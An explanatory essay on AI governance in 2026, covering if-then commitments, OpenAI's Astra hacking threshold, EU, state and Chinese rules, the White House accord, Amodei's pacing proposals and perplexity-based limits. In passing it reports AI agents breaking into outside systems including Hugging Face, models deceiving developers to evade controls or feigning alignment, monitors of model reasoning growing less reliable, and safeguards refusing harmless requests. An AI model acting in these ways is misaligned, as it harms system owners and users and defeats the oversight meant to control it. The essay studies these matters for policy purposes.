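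Hindsight makes people who gave warnings look wiser than they were, because somebody predicts almost everything and most people forget the predictions that fail. The failed predictions include OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 and many of the fears about recombinant DNA. A company that obeyed every warning would never release anything. But the warnings about Bard and GPT-4o were specific, and they came from the companies' own staff, who had tried the products.

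Most of the genuine surprises involved agents working for long periods with little supervision, or tools used in conditions their makers hadn't reproduced. Rules that only listed known dangers would not have covered them.

### What can be settled in advance

Drug regulators don't know what next year's medicines will do, yet a drug company already knows whose approval it will need and what kinds of trial it must run. Rules about procedure don't require anyone to predict the product. Governments and AI companies could have settled several such matters before ChatGPT existed:

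- who may approve a release, and who can overrule them
- which test results stop it
- who pays if the model causes harm
- whom the company must tell after a failure, and how soon.

OpenAI has answered the first of these for itself. Under its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Everyone in that chain answers to the company. The GPT-4o update shows why the second matters. OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy, but no rule required the company to take their unease into account. OpenAI wrote such a rule afterwards, but it could have done so at any time since it first asked people to try its models.

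Liability is especially useful when nobody can foresee the harm. If a company must pay for any harm its model causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. That incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay, so liability can't be the only rule.

Other things have to wait for experience. Nobody could have known from first principles how many people would ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, or how many harmless requests Fable 5's safeguards would refuse. Thresholds and error rates therefore need revising as evidence comes in. But companies can often get the knowledge that supposedly justifies early release from much more limited use. Epic could have run its tool silently in several hospitals, compared the predictions with patients' outcomes, and found most of the missed cases before any doctor relied on it. OpenAI learned about its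 long-running model from a limited group of its own staff.

### If a test shows X, do Y

A conditional commitment lets people settle on a response before they know whether they will need it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer waits. People who doubt that AI will ever be dangerous can make the same commitment as people who are sure it will be, because it requires little unless the capability appears. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six capabilities that might serve as the condition.

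OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a good example of how this works.

1. **The condition.** OpenAI's framework includes a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
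2. **The response.** For a model at the lower "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before release. For one at the Critical level, it must do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model.
3. **The first warning.** Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level. OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down.
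4. **More evidence.** On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and said it was strengthening its monitoring and security.
5. **The finding.** On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so, and required stronger safeguards. It released the model at about that time, with the strongest hacking abilities going to trusted testers first.

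The third step is the most encouraging, because OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the danger and didn't wait for proof. That is the opposite of the attitude Brundage had complained about the year before. Euronews' *OpenAI slows down its model development amid cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused key stages of its most advanced training for two weeks. The commitment deserves only part of the credit, however, because the pause came a month after the attack on Hugging Face, which had given the company another strong reason to stop.

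The condition is also much more precise than the response. An outsider with access to Astra could test whether it breaks into well-protected systems, but nobody can test whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced a risk, because the company decides what is sufficient. The framework's exception for less careful rivals also still applies. The finding came less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

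A harsher criticism is that people stop caring about a condition once a model meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a cautious person in 2020 committing to stop if AI behaves deceptively or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close, and companies have carried on. The essay proposes that companies now act as if they had made that commitment.

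Holding companies to every condition written in advance goes too far as a general policy, because someone writing in 2020 would have chosen some conditions badly. For example, a weak model that lies in a test may not endanger anyone. But a company that drops a condition should have to explain why it no longer matters, preferably before its own model is close to meeting it.

Rules can improve by trial and error too. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wants risk rules to be developed like AI products, starting with an early version that people then improve. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI likewise asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable.

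This applies Collingridge's remedy, keeping things correctable, to the rules themselves. It removes the best excuse for having no rules, which is that nobody yet knows enough to write perfect ones. But a weak rule may not draw complaints the way a bad product does, because it may suit everyone involved until something terrible happens. A company that writes its own rules can also weaken them, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy in February 2026.

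## Which rules must be met before an AI model is released?

As of December 2026, no American law written for AI requires a company to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but it used export controls, which Congress created for other purposes. Most existing rules make companies publish their plans beforehand and report failures afterwards. The European Union can also order a company to withdraw a model, and China makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public.

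| Rule | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | After an incident | Who checks, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission if the model will pass a size threshold | Mostly outside the law | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents | The Commission: fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and orders to withdraw a model |
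| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Cover internal use in the safety framework and send the state regular summaries of its risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing | Much as in California | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general: up to $1 million for a first violation |
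| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Nothing | Much as in California | Much as in California | Report serious incidents | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| China, current rules | Nothing | Exempt | Pass a security assessment and register | Remove illegal content and report it | The internet regulator, which can suspend the service |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Offer the government early access (voluntary) | Nothing | No penalty |
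| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor the model during training (voluntary) | Keep the same controls running | Have controls, an outside audit and board oversight (voluntary) | Fix the problems that auditors find | An auditor and the company's own board: no penalty |

### Europe

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models that were already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

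The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, contrasts these binding rules with the voluntary American ones.

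The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. A developer decides for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model if it disagrees. The possible fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if it kept earning what it did in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team wrote it up. But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it might not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release.

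### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risks it assessed and any role outside evaluators played. The law protects employees who report dangers. Unusually, it also covers internal use, requiring developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they run themselves.

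SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and keeping to it. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it published the new version with its reasons. The law's main achievement is that companies can now be fined for breaking their published promises, but the fine is small. The maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

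New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, leaving a law close to California's but with a shorter reporting deadline.

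Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records can find broken promises that the public would never notice. But a yearly audit is slow when models come out every few weeks.

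California's definition of a "frontier" model is already badly out of date, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figure counts every stage of training, as California's does, Anthropic had no legal duty to publish a risk report when it released those models. The threshold looked sensible in 2025, but within about a year better algorithms had made it possible to build leading models below it. Europe's lower threshold is less outdated.

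The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it even if it had happened in California. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute.

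### China

Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. China therefore has a stricter check before release than the United States. The assessment largely concerns whether a chatbot will produce material the government forbids, including political material, rather than whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid. The rules also exempt models used only for research or internally.

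China may later pass a broader AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use. China hasn't yet passed the law, so it's unclear what the penalties will be or whether officials will enforce it against leading Chinese companies.

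### What Washington has asked for

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets companies show the government their most powerful models before release. CGTN reports that worry about Anthropic's Mythos prompted it. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, the companies wanted 14, and the final order set 30. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) add that it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a measure that applies after the harm has occurred.

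Even this order nearly failed. David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, reportedly called him to warn that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but said the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases. Ten days after signing the order, the government showed with Fable 5 that it could already stop a model at will, but no law specified when it would do so.

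After OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside systems, Trump brought industry leaders to the White House on 29 September to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

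1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

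The voluntary White House accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. A determined board committee could hold a model back, but directors already had that power. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated it as a completed job, while Amodei called it only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies already followed several of the practices.

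The accord's one advantage over the state laws is that it covers training. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards, and mentions that legislators might later turn these into law. The meetings will have been useful if that happens, but otherwise six companies will have promised to supervise themselves in a year when self-supervision had gone badly.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

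The most detailed proposals for acting earlier come from Amodei, who heads a company that they would restrict. In September 2026 he proposed three steps towards pacing frontier AI development. Companies would first let evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. He thought the steps could overlap and expected some to be much harder than others.

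The other rules depend on embedded evaluators. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its staff. An evaluator at an AI company would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trained a model as well as how the finished model behaved. Outside testers who get a finished model for a week can't do most of this. An evaluator inside OpenAI in May 2026 could have seen the agents' messages to one another and asked why the tests were continuing.

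In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
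- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. A company might, for instance, have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

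In June Amodei had compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. By November he wanted officials to be able to intervene before a company had finished a model or used it internally. Such a rule would have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He also wanted a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had complained of something similar when it lost Fable 5.

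#### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. It has let in embedded evaluators and put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

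Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This would slow development only slightly. If a company produced such a model every two months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by less than a quarter, and by even less in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and extending a waiting period is easier than introducing one.

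#### Is it in Anthropic's interest?

Critics suspect that a leading company asks for rules to protect its lead. Anthropic can afford evaluators and licensed tests that a small competitor may not be able to afford, and a limit on every company's pace would make the leader harder to overtake. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

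Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him asking that states be free to go further in most areas, and that a company which complies with the law still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Amodei would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. A company looking for protection would want one mild federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

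Mowshowitz agrees with him about state laws and liability, but is unimpressed by Anthropic's conduct. He thinks the company is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, which encourages others to join both races, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but this promise is weaker because outsiders cannot tell when that condition has been met.

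Anthropic has made outside assessment difficult. In a report on AI research at the company, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled by October, probably because Anthropic was using AI to automate the work. The true figure could be anything from a 30 per cent increase to a tripling. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish the company's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms.

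Companies have legitimate reasons to keep both figures from rivals. But evaluators can't confirm that a company has slowed down if they can't see how it uses its computing power. As long as access is voluntary, the company chooses which questions evaluators may ask. A law could let them see everything and restrict only what they publish.

### Limiting the pace by perplexity

To slow down together, companies need a way to measure how far they have got. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

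During pretraining, a language model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. Suppose that a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To find its perplexity:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
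2. Average them. The result, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss.
3. Raise *e* to that power. The result is 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that predicted text perfectly would score zero. Pachocki thinks this simple skill of prediction underlies most of what AI can do, because a model must learn something about the world to predict text about it well.

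OpenAI published its own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token has risen from about 37 per cent to more than 45. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, which is a probability of about 50 per cent on the same assumption, but he doesn't know what they will be.

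He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and are becoming less reliable. Developers would then set the next limit. Companies' own frameworks contain similar conditional commitments, but this one would apply to everybody and take effect before a company finished training. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which danger will come next.

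#### Does it measure the right thing?

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies split text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a 30 per cent chance, that word adds 1.2 to the sum. If a rival's system splits the same word into two tokens that also add 1.2 in total, the average is only 0.6 per token, so the rival's score looks much better although its model is no more capable. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this isn't hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, but companies would still have to agree on the test text.

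A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Companies then improve a model with reinforcement learning and give it more time to reason before it answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same in OpenAI's own figures, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

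In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models whose pretraining was equally good, scores on a combined index of many tests still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably put more effort into the other methods once pretraining was restricted. Halving the speed would still be a big change, and Pachocki said that the limits should include other measurements.

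In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limiting finished models at all. He argues that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause, so a company could leap ahead once the pause ended, and anyone who stole the discoveries could use them immediately. He would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before using their models. He also doubts that anybody will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume. That doubt applies to every pause with a condition for ending it. The condition has to be hard enough for the pause to do some good, but if nobody can meet it, the pause amounts to a ban.

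Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own pretraining curve. He called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to make up for. He mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and perplexity doesn't show how much of the research AI is doing. Still, within two weeks of Pachocki's post, two fierce competitors had published numbers they used to keep secret.

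#### May competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make. A joint promise not to train better models might protect the public, but it could also look like a cartel, since customers would wait longer for better products and existing products would face less competition. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

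Companies could reduce the antitrust risk by each adopting the same limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes the proposal. Courts are less likely to object to separate decisions, but each company could then drop its limit at any time. Altman has connected the idea to the standards that companies promised to work on under the White House accord. The accord gives them a reason to meet, but a president's approval doesn't change antitrust law. Congress could grant an exemption or, better, set the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

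### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei, who would let companies continue at a slower pace under supervision. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

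The bill's most sharply criticized provision also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. If the traits already appear in products millions of people use for ordinary work, the ban would destroy a lot of value to prevent something that may be years away. But a ban without precursors would be nearly useless, because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until somebody has built it. The sensible response is to choose the precursors more carefully, and Casar may be moving that way. In November he described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

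That is close to Amodei's speed limit, and it would be just as hard to enforce. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so lawmakers would have to specify how much of the research people must still do and what counts as doing it. A manager who approves a thousand AI-written experiments without reading them is only nominally involved. Inspectors would need to be inside the companies to tell whether people were really doing the research, which is another reason to decide early about embedded evaluators.

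### China and Congress

Proposals to slow down meet the objection that China won't. Amodei takes this seriously because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, so he wants to slow China too. According to Stanton, he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, guard models against theft, and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another's. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

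This works for a delay of weeks or months, because the best Chinese models are some months behind. It is less convincing for a ban with no end date, because export controls slow a rival without stopping it. Sanders and Casar would eventually need China to accept the same limit, and so would Amodei's third step. That step has barely begun, though the White House agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls may also make such cooperation harder, since China would have to trust a country that is trying to hold it back.

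None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass, and that they are unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. New York's and Illinois's rules take effect next, on 1 January, but neither state will be able to stop a release.
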